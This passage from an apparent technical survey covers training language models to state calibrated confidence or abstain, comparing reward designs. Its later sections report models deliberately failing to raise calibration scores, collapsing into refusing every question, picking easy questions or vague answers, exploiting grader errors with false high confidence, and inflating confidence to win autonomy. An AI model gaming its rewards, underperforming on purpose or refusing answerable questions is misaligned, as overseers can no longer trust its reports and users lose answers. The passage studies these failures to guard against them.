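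GPT-5's Brier score on BeyondAIME was 0.208. It solved 68% of the problems, so reporting 68% confidence every time would have scored about 0.218, and its actual confidence reports added very little information. The small model solved only 39.5%, but its reports were much more informative. It had been trained on mathematics problems with this same kind of scoring, so the result shows what such training can achieve but doesn't show that small models' confidence reports are generally more informative.

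*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning with a clipped logarithmic score. According to Damani and colleagues, it rewards calibration but has no separate reward for correct answers, and its tests do not include reasoning tasks. RLCR is therefore better suited to training models to solve problems and judge their solutions at the same time.

### Training only the reported number

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning. Their method first has the model answer a question and checks the answer. It then looks at the point where the model is about to write its confidence and reads the probability wᵢ it gives to each number i from 0 to 100. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

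Σ wᵢ(y − i/100)².

ConfTuner's loss is the Brier penalty averaged over every number the model might have written. Reinforcement learning has to try different numbers and score each one, while ConfTuner calculates the scores for all 101 from a single graded answer. The loss is lowest on average when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its chance of being right.

ConfTuner needs only 2,000 training questions, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows results for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on HotpotQA and tested on that dataset and four others.

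| Model | HotpotQA ECE: before | After | Mean ECE on other datasets: before | After | Mean AUROC on all five: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

With the same proper score, the method greatly improved Llama's calibration but left Qwen badly calibrated, even on the kind of question it had trained on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model and how well the optimisation works.

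The training also improved Llama's confidence ratings when the researchers asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of percentages. Its average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the original model. The researchers also trained a version of Llama to judge GPT-4o's answers. Its estimates had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own. This could be useful to customers of a commercial model, who can't retrain it themselves.

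ConfTuner is a sensible choice for a developer who is satisfied with a model's answers but wants better confidence estimates. RLCR needs much more compute, but it also improves the answers. Their ECEs on HotpotQA don't show which method calibrates better, because the models and dataset versions differ.

### Later versions of RLCR

Some later tests found that RLCR reduces accuracy more than the original experiment suggested. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and had them report their confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answers. The method penalises a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and penalises both confidences when the answer is wrong.

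| Model | Mathematics accuracy: correctness-only | RLCR | RL-ARC | ECE on unfamiliar subjects: correctness-only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered the accuracy of the Llama model by more than seven points. In theory, its reward favours the answer most likely to be right, but training may not find the policy with the highest reward.

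RL-ARC is better calibrated, but in theory its extra penalties make the reward improper. Let r be the stated confidence in the reasoning, and suppose the method subtracts (q − r)² from the reward for a right answer and r² from the reward for a wrong one. The best report is then q = p/[1 + p(1 − p)], which is below p unless p is 0% or 100%. A model that is 70% sure maximizes its expected reward by saying 58%. Giving the penalties less weight reduces the understatement but doesn't remove it.

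Understating confidence helps a model that would otherwise be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so part of the improvement in ECE may come from generally lower stated confidence. That can't explain all of it, since RL-ARC also raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC on unfamiliar subjects from 0.66 to 0.69. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the AUROC stayed at 0.54.

Another extension suits questions with several plausible answers, such as a medical diagnosis from a few symptoms. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list several different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. After training on 25,000 cases, the model listed an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses in a set of three, compared with 0.65 when an ordinary RLCR model made three separate attempts. It also used less than half as many tokens.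 But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for the ordinary model. That makes it a poor choice for someone who will read only the first diagnosis, though a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to rule out might accept the lower accuracy.

### Rewards for abstaining

A training reward can also work like a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts L points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) uses L = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being correct is above 50%.

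Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models with different values of L, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They began with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. With L = 0, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong. With L = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined to answer about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones.

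Higher penalties made training riskier. With L = 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles for a time before it resumed answering most of them. With L = 20, it ended up declining everything. A model can get stuck this way because, when all its sampled responses are "I don't know", they all earn zero and the algorithm has no better response to reinforce.

The next table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The last three columns show each model's answers rescored under three penalties, in points per 100 questions.

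| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| L = 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| L = 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each model scores best under the penalty it trained with. Training with L = 1 looks worthwhile, because it removed almost half the errors and lost only one right answer per 100 questions. Raising L to 10 removed another 3.5 errors per 100 questions but lost nearly 25 right answers.

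Mohamadi and colleagues also chained five models, starting with the most cautious and passing each declined question to a less cautious one. The chain got 90.0% of the problems right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers got 91.1% right. Leaving out the last model reduced wrong answers to 6.9% and right answers to 88.5%, about the same as the L = 1 model alone. The chain is therefore mainly a substitute for repeated sampling that takes less computation.

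### One model for every threshold

If every user wants a different penalty, training a new model for each one is impractical. An alternative is to put the threshold t in the prompt, vary it during training and set the penalty to match, so that one model learns to follow all thresholds.

Before training a model to state probabilities, Wu and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to train one to answer only when its confidence exceeded a threshold t. They drew t at random between 0% and 100% for each training question and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). The model learned to abstain, but about equally often whatever t was. It even declined questions at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

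Three other experiments had little more success:

- Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better, which suggests that the first model had mostly learned to treat the changing penalty as noise.
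- Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions. Raising t from 65% to 85% lowered the share of questions it answered by 2.0 points. When the prompt stated the threshold but the reward ignored it, the share fell by 2.2 points, so there was no sign that linking the reward to the threshold had improved control.
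- Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on target decisions at two thresholds. The model didn't follow other thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when the prompt contained one extra line. A version trained at four thresholds did answer less as t rose, but it failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions often differed from the rule it had trained on.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) identifies a cause of the first failure in GRPO, the algorithm Wu and colleagues used, and offers a way to fix it. GRPO compares several responses to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

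Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four abstain. At t = 50%, the wrong answers earn −1 and the abstentions 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions. At t = 90%, the wrong answers earn −9. The average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are again −1 and +1. The penalty is nine times as large, but the incentive to abstain is the same.

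The division cancels the penalty whenever a group contains only two different rewards. The size of the penalty has a direct effect only if a group includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

Their method, RLEC, subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A few questions with high thresholds can then dominate training, because the penalty is 9 at t = 90% and 99 at t = 99%. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. The scaling doesn't change the rule p > t. The model learns from the large early penalties that thresholds matter, and the smaller later penalties keep training stable.

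Both parts seem necessary. The model ignored t again when the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, and it also failed to distinguish thresholds when they kept b at 1 throughout. Terven's team had used the same rewards as b = 1 without that division, so their weak result fits this finding, although their training was also much shorter.

With RLEC, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to adjust how often it abstained to the accuracy threshold t. As t rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested at the highest threshold. When results were averaged over 1,024 attempts per AIME problem, the model responded to changes in t of a single percentage point.

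### Why a number is easier to train than a decision

Standard methods worked for training models to state a probability, but training one model to follow a threshold required a redesigned algorithm. One reason is that each graded answer gives more feedback when the model states a probability. A stated probability stands for a bet at every threshold, so grading one answer settles all of those bets. When the prompt sets the threshold, grading an answer settles only the bet at that threshold. If the model abstains, there is no answer to grade, so training gets no feedback on whether abstaining was a mistake.

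When a model states its confidence as a number, the algorithm can also compare responses that are all right or all wrong. If eight responses are all right, the Brier reward is higher for those with higher confidence, and if all eight are wrong, it is higher for those with lower confidence. In a threshold task, eight right answers earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore preserves the signal from a stated number, although it removes the signal from a stated penalty. He and colleagues, however, cite evidence that this division can encourage overconfidence.

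Another advantage of the RLCR reward is that it always stays between −1 and 1. By contrast, if a wrong answer is penalized by t/(1 − t) and t is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the average penalty for a wrong answer is infinite.

Finally, when a model reports its confidence as a number, a separate program can apply the threshold. This avoids the trouble Moon's small models had applying one themselves.

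Terven and colleagues' most successful method supports this division of labour. They used the logarithmic score to train a separate copy of the model, the selector, to judge whether each answer was right. They then recalibrated its estimates and applied the threshold outside the model. On trivia questions, the system with the selector answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong. With a filter based on the original model's recalibrated P(True), it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. Training one selector took about a third as long as one of their reinforcement learning runs.

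The easier method doesn't always score higher, though. In experiments by Mohamadi et al., models trained for a particular penalty outscored an RLCR-style model with an external threshold, especially at high penalties. He et al. compared RLEC with RLCR by averaging scores over thresholds from 0% to 90%. RLCR scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), while RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236).

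The larger model's advantage came mainly from factual questions, where RLCR was more overconfident. RLCR scored slightly higher on four of the five mathematics and science tests. The two methods made similar numbers of errors when they answered the same share of questions, so RLEC's main advantage is in deciding how many to answer. RLEC also offers finer control, because the RLCR model reported only multiples of 10%, and an external program can't tell apart answers with the same number. For most developers, a stated probability is still simpler, because it works for every threshold and the user can see it.

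### Small models and short answers

The largest model in these experiments has 30 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Larger models may have better internal signals for the reward to bring out, but they also get more answers right, which leaves fewer mistakes to learn from. The results don't show which effect is stronger.

Almost all the training questions have short answers that a program can check, such as a name or a number, but the program can still mark them incorrectly. Terven's team reviewed 150 responses to trivia and search-engine questions and found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. The sample wasn't random, so the overall error rate is unknown. A reward based on such marks teaches a model to predict the program's marking mistakes as well as its own mistakes.

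Wu and colleagues moved towards scoring longer answers by having the model state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution. They had no labels showing which steps were correct, so they combined the confidences into one number and rewarded the model according to how well that number matched whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the confidences worked poorly for individual steps. If all ten steps of a wrong solution carry 80%, the product is a suitably low 11%, even though the confidence in every step is fairly high. Using the lowest confidence instead gives the model a reason to identify the weakest step. On BeyondAIME, this raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct. The method still depends on a final answer that a program can check, which an essay or a business plan doesn't have.

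### Uneven transfer to new subjects

Calibration learned on one subject only partly carries over to others. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets. When the model gave different answers across several attempts at a question, its confidences in them should have added up to no more than 100%. Their sum was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other datasets.

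Models trained this way have the most trouble with obscure factual questions. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA and described its calibration as comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its smoothed ECE of 0.459 was close to Gemini's 0.451 but clearly worse than Grok's 0.307. The model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of that size means its average confidence was about 50%. Training had raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, which means its confidence scores had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they were still far too high overall. The critic, which had done very well on mathematics, transferred even less well, with a smoothed ECE of 0.665.

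The threshold methods had the same difficulty. Terven and colleagues' selector did well on trivia, but on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it scored slightly below a system that never answers. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, both RLCR and RLEC also scored worse than never answering when used with the 30-billion-parameter model. RLEC's accuracy on the questions it answered averaged 37 percentage points below the requested level.

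## How a model can raise its score without honest reports

A reward for calibration improves a model's reports only if the model can't raise its score in some other way. It may be able to do that by changing its answers or choosing which questions to answer. Researchers have seen language models learn during training to fail on purpose and to refuse every question. The evidence for exaggeration in contests comes from studies of people, and the evidence for predictions that change their own outcome comes from mathematics and simulations.

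### Deliberate errors

A model that knows its answer is wrong can report 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. Suppose the reward is

y − k(q − y)²,

where k is the weight of the Brier penalty. RLCR uses k = 1. A model that answers as well as it can and reports its confidence honestly earns an average of

p − kp(1 − p) = p[1 − k(1 − p)].

A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0. An honest attempt scores less than that on average whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, this threshold is 50%. At p = 30%, for example, an honest attempt averages 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so failing on purpose gives a higher score. With k = 1, an honest attempt averages p², which is never below 0, so failing on purpose never raises the expected score.

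With the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is below zero unless the model is certain. A deliberate error at 0% confidence earns 0, so a model that maximised this reward would deliberately fail every question it wasn't sure of. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt, which can be compared with the 0 that a deliberate error earns in every row.

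| Reward | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, y | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| y − (q − y)² | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| y − 2(q − y)² | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| y + logarithmic score | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

Training can produce these behaviors without the model planning them. If the model gives up in a few sampled responses and those score higher than its serious attempts, training makes giving up more common.

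### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues raised this worry when they introduced RLCR, and showed that their reward avoids the problem. A year later, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that other rewards do cause deliberate errors. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of mathematics problems, DeepMath and BigMath, and on two versions of HotpotQA. In HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions come with both paragraphs needed to answer them, medium questions with one, and hard questions with neither. The table gives the share of questions the model got right after training.

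| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath | BigMath | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.4% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| y − 2(q − y)² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| y + logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 63.4% | 64.7% |
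| y − (q − y)² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 40.6% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| y + 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 43.3% | 66.6% | 65.4% |

With either score alone, the model gave almost no right answers. With k = 2, it gave fewer right answers on HotpotQA-Modified than with correctness-only training, and the drop grew with difficulty: about a sixth on easy questions, nearly half on medium ones and more than half on hard ones.

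Tan and colleagues published hand-picked examples of responses to three questions from the end of the k = 2 run. For one question, all eight attempts named the same company with 60% or 70% confidence. For another, all eight gave up with replies such as "Unknown" at 0% confidence. For the third, six gave up and two answered "Hog" with 60% and 70% confidence. The grader marks "Unknown" wrong, so the model was using it as a safe wrong answer.

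Answering "Unknown" isn't a lie, and some users would prefer it to a guess, but the model had stopped giving answers it could have got right. It also now reported the same 0% confidence whether it had a 40% chance of answering a question correctly or no chance at all.

The results with k = 2 differ sharply between datasets, probably because a model with little idea which questions it will get right must rely on its average accuracy. On DeepMath, that average was 42%, below the 50% needed for an honest attempt to score better than giving up, and the model gave up on every question. On BigMath and the original HotpotQA, it was about 66%, and the model rarely gave up. On HotpotQA-Modified, the average was again 42%, but the model could tell from the missing paragraphs which questions were hard, so it could fail selectively. This explanation also fits the larger Qwen3-4B, which reached high accuracy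 on DeepMath and did not fail deliberately there.

The theory doesn't predict every result, though. On the hardest third of BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B was right 32% of the time under both correctness-only training and k = 2, even though it could have scored higher with k = 2 by failing. With the logarithmic score and a correctness reward of 1, failing gives a higher expected score at any p below about 65%, a wider range than with k = 2. Yet Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, kept its accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified under that logarithmic reward, while with k = 2 it abstained on 67% of the hard questions.

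### Removing the incentive to fail

Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards never make failing pay. Let R(q) be the reward for a right answer reported at confidence q, and W(q) the reward for a wrong one. The reward must be proper, which for smooth functions means that

R′(q)/(1 − q) = −W′(q)/q ≥ 0.

A right answer must also score at least as high as a wrong one when confidence in both is near zero, so R(0) ≥ W(0). These conditions are necessary and sufficient.

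To see why, suppose the model's chance of being right, p, rises slightly and it keeps reporting honestly. Its average reward changes at the rate R(p) − W(p), because a tiny change in the report has no first-order effect on the average reward when the report is honest. In a proper reward, R rises and W falls as confidence grows, so R − W is smallest at zero confidence. If R − W isn't negative there, a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward.

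For the reward y − k(q − y)², R(0) is 1 − k and W(0) is 0, so k must be at most 1 to keep a right answer from scoring below a wrong one at the same confidence. With k = 2, a right answer reported at 10% confidence earns −0.62, while a wrong one earns −0.02.

A correctness reward can fix any score with bounded penalties if the reward is at least as large as the gap between W(0) and R(0). The logarithmic score gives a right answer at 0% confidence an infinite penalty. Clipping the reported confidence makes this penalty finite, but not necessarily small enough for the reward to offset. In the experiments, the lowest possible confidence was about 0.5%, at which a right answer has a logarithmic score of −5.3. A correctness reward of 1 was too small to offset that, so the model still failed on purpose. Multiplying the score by 0.19 reduced the largest penalty to 1, and the deliberate errors disappeared.

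A scoring rule that removes the incentive to fail can still give a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. When a model has a 10% chance of being correct, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.10 under a correctness-only reward but only 0.01 with k = 1. Qwen3-4B initially declined 27% of the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified. Correctness-only training cut this to 6%, while training with k = 1 reduced it only to 25%.

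Another reward gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It meets both conditions, but when p is small, the expected reward for an attempt with honestly reported confidence is only about p²/2. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B solved only 26% of the DeepMath problems.

A developer might want the model to give up on questions where its confidence is below some threshold t. Since giving up earns a higher expected score when confidence is below 1 − 1/k, the developer can set k = 1/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, k would be 4. Tan and colleagues describe a more general construction of this kind. However, the DeepMath result suggests that a model that can't yet rank its answers may learn to give up on all of them.

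Calibration rewards that don't use a stated confidence number have the same weakness. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, sample several answers to a question and treat agreement among them as confidence. Their calibration reward is higher when a right answer matches the other samples and when a wrong answer doesn't. Eight different wrong answers therefore get the same calibration reward as eight identical right ones. When accuracy is low, the easiest way to raise this reward is to make the wrong answers more varied. Yu, Niu and colleagues therefore add a correctness reward.

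Yu and colleagues' comparison of methods offers some further evidence. *Rewarding Doubt*, which has no separate correctness reward, lowered a Mistral model's accuracy from 68% to 55% on TriviaQA and from 42% to 19% on NQ-Open. It barely changed a Qwen model's accuracy on either dataset. Deliberate errors would explain the drop, but the researchers did not test whether the Mistral model could still have answered those questions correctly.

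Even with a sound reward, training can settle on a false report that scores better than the model's initial reports. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, the stated confidence stuck at about 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept improving. The model's written analysis expressed high confidence, so it was probably using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. If 42% of answers are right, always saying 10% gives a Brier score of 0.35, where lower is better, and always saying 95% gives 0.52. The false report therefore scores better than the usual overconfidence, although an honest one would score better still. This advantage can't fully explain the problem, because the same thing happened in a run with the correctness-only reward, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs, and they left the faulty ones out of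 their results.

### Abstaining on everything

A reward that deducts L points for an error and gives 0 for abstaining can teach a model to decline every question, as Mohamadi and colleagues found when the penalty was high. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the algorithm pushes the model to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer.

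This can suppress good answers too. Suppose L is 3, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the rest. Answering scores an average of 0.6 on the easier half and −1.4 on the harder half, or −0.4 overall. The best policy is to answer only the easier half, which averages 0.3 across all questions. But if training mainly changes how readily the model answers all questions, making it answer less often raises the average reward from −0.4 towards zero. A developer would then see the reward improve steadily while the model answered fewer questions, including ones it would probably get right.

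Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the model then has trouble recovering. Let c be the chance that it answers a question. Training adjusts c through an internal score, and the push on that score is

c(1 − c)[p − L(1 − p)].

The factor in square brackets is the average gain from answering. The factor c(1 − c) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, even a question with a large average gain has almost no influence on training.

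Developers usually add a penalty, called KL divergence, for moving too far from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that this penalty has the same factor c(1 − c), so it fades along with the reward signal and may not get a silent model to answer again. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some of the time, because the penalty would then grow without limit as c approaches zero.

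In their analysis, collapse requires three conditions: answering everything must lose points on average, abstaining must be a separate action, and the questions must share a limited internal signal that controls whether the model answers. If each question had its own control, the model would learn the correct threshold. The proofs cover simplified models, not ordinary language models, in which the same parameters control both whether to answer and what to write.

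However, experiments on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters support the mechanism. Within ten training steps, the reward made the models stop answering questions they could still solve. The larger model later began answering again, as the theory predicts, though this was a single run.

He and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their standard deviation can cancel the penalty. The division also moves the threshold for answering. If only one of the eight responses in a group gives an answer, its adjusted reward is +2.6 if correct and −2.6 if wrong, so answering breaks even at p = 50% whatever the value of L. With L = 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, so any answering that remains after the collapse follows the wrong threshold.

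Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, using a proper score and a correctness reward, and applying the confidence threshold for abstaining only when people use the model. The model then can't get stuck abstaining during training. In their experiments, this improved coverage, accuracy and calibration. *KARL* keeps abstention in training but delays it. The first stage identifies which questions the model can answer, and the second teaches it when to abstain.

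*TIAR* (2026) keeps rewards of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones but varies the credit for abstaining. It proposes a credit of 1 − 2x, where x is the share of attempts at a question that are right. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on hard questions, but abstaining is still better exactly when x is below 50%, because an attempt earns 2x − 1 on average. When every attempt fails, the credit reaches 1, the same as for a right answer. In theory, a model could exploit this by answering wrongly a few times and abstaining the rest of the time.

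### Easy questions and vague answers

If a model can choose which questions to answer, its average score can improve while its reports stay the same. The ten hypothetical answers from earlier, with the graded reports of 80% and 40%, have an average Brier score of 0.20. If the model answers only the five questions on which it reports 80%, its score improves to 0.16, although it has learned nothing and a user gets half as many answers.

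Adding up the rewards avoids this. Under y − (q − y)², all ten answers earn 4.0 points, while the five easier ones alone earn 3.2. An unanswered question earns nothing and an honest attempt earns p² on average, so skipping questions never raises the expected total. A tester can also fix the list of questions in advance and report coverage next to the score.

These remedies fail if the model also writes the questions. When GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures it expected to have a fair chance of settling, it could have improved its calibration by choosing easier ones. The results show no sign that it did, since it greatly overestimated its success.

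A model can exploit the same weakness within a single question by answering vaguely. Suppose it is asked when a bridge opened, and it gives "1932" a 40% chance of being right, "the 1930s" 90% and "the twentieth century" 99%. If the grader accepts all three, honest reports earn 0.16, 0.81 and 0.98 on average. All three reports are calibrated, but the least useful answer scores highest.

On short questions, a tester can stop a model from raising its score with vague answers by specifying how precise an answer must be and marking anything vaguer as wrong. If the question asks for a date, the tester can also ask for a probability for each decade, so that the model cannot choose an easier claim.

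Scoring is harder to protect from gaming when the text is longer. Tan and colleagues describe a recent method in which a model states its confidence in every sentence, and a logarithmic rule scores each sentence according to whether a judge finds it factually correct. A safe, obvious sentence scores better under such a rule than a specific and uncertain one, so a grader would also have to check whether the text contains the information the user asked for.

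Language models do write noncommittal replies, as they did in Moon's experiments. But those models weren't being trained on a confidence reward, so their vagueness isn't evidence that they had learned to exploit one.

### Satisfying the grader

A scoring rule rewards a model for predicting the grader's decision, so the model can score higher by writing answers that the grader wrongly accepts. If the model can detect that an answer is false but predicts that the grader will mark it correct, it scores highest by reporting 100% confidence. A proper scoring rule then makes the deception more convincing by rewarding high confidence in a false answer.

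Simple graders can mark wrong answers as correct. In their HotpotQA experiments, Tan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.7. This rule rightly accepts "W. Chump & Sons" for "W. Chump & Sons Limited", but it would also accept "the 1998 FIFA World Cup" for "the 1994 FIFA World Cup", since four of the five words match. A model unsure of the year could therefore report near-certainty and be rewarded for it.

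Using a language model as the grader doesn't remove the problem. Tan and colleagues used two models to grade whether Gemma 4 E2B, before training, had declined to answer hard HotpotQA-Modified questions. One classified 42% of the responses as abstentions, and the other classified 59%.

These examples show that graders make mistakes, and Tan and colleagues warn that such mistakes can affect a model's stated confidence. The examples don't show a model seeking out those mistakes, but there is a theoretical reason to expect it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that training on human feedback can produce a model that deceptively inflates its apparent performance if the evaluators can see only part of what it does.

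The best defence is to check a sample of answers more carefully than the training grader does, concentrating on wrong answers given with high confidence. If accuracy under the careful check stops rising while the reward keeps rising, the model is probably learning to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Keeping the careful check out of the reward matters because the model could otherwise learn to exploit it too.

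### When only first place counts

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses two forecasters and one event to show how a prize for first place rewards exaggeration. Anna believes the event has an 80% chance, and Ben believes it has a 90% chance. The one with the better Brier score wins.

If both are honest, Ben's forecast is closer when the event happens, so Anna wins only when it doesn't, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens. This raises her estimated chance of winning to 80% and worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0225. Ben can respond by going above 95%, and both end up reporting probabilities close to 100%. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

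People in real contests have submitted forecasts chosen to place well instead of their honest estimates. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Landgraf modelled the games and the forecasts that rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

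Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make an honest report strictly better for the forecaster than any other. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but the contest has only a few possible results, so some changes to a report don't affect who wins.

Their remedy is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of the prize. For two forecasters and one event, it can give Anna a winning probability of

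½(1 + Anna's score − Ben's score),

where each score is 1 − (q − y)². Anna can't change Ben's score, so she maximises her chance by maximising her own expected score. If Ben reports 90%, she expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 80%, and 49.4% by reporting 95%.

The disadvantage is that chance largely decides who wins the prize. With many independent events, the organiser can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of choosing the best forecaster then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

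For language models, the main danger is how people choose between them. A developer who submits several versions of a model to a small public test and publishes only the best result favours versions that took extreme positions and got lucky. Publishing every version's score and using more questions would reduce this advantage.

A model can also have a reason to exaggerate its confidence if a high report brings some other benefit, such as permission to act without supervision. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* models this strategic inflation. Suppose a system receives a benefit worth 0.04 points whenever it reports at least 90%, and its score otherwise depends only on the Brier penalty. Overstating a true confidence of p as 90% adds (0.9 − p)² to the expected penalty, which is less than 0.04 when p is above 70%. The system therefore maximizes its expected score by reporting 90% whenever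 its true confidence is between 70% and 90%. A larger penalty narrows this range, but to choose the right penalty, a developer must know how much the benefit is worth to the system. This result is also theoretical.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A deliberate error is a simple case of a forecaster changing the outcome it is scored on. Forecasts about the world can also change the outcome if people act on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster couldn't influence the event.

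Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw more money when the forecast is higher. If the AI announces probability q, the actual probability becomes

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

A forecast q is honest if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(q) = q. The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table uses the Brier score to compare them with two dishonest forecasts.

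| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

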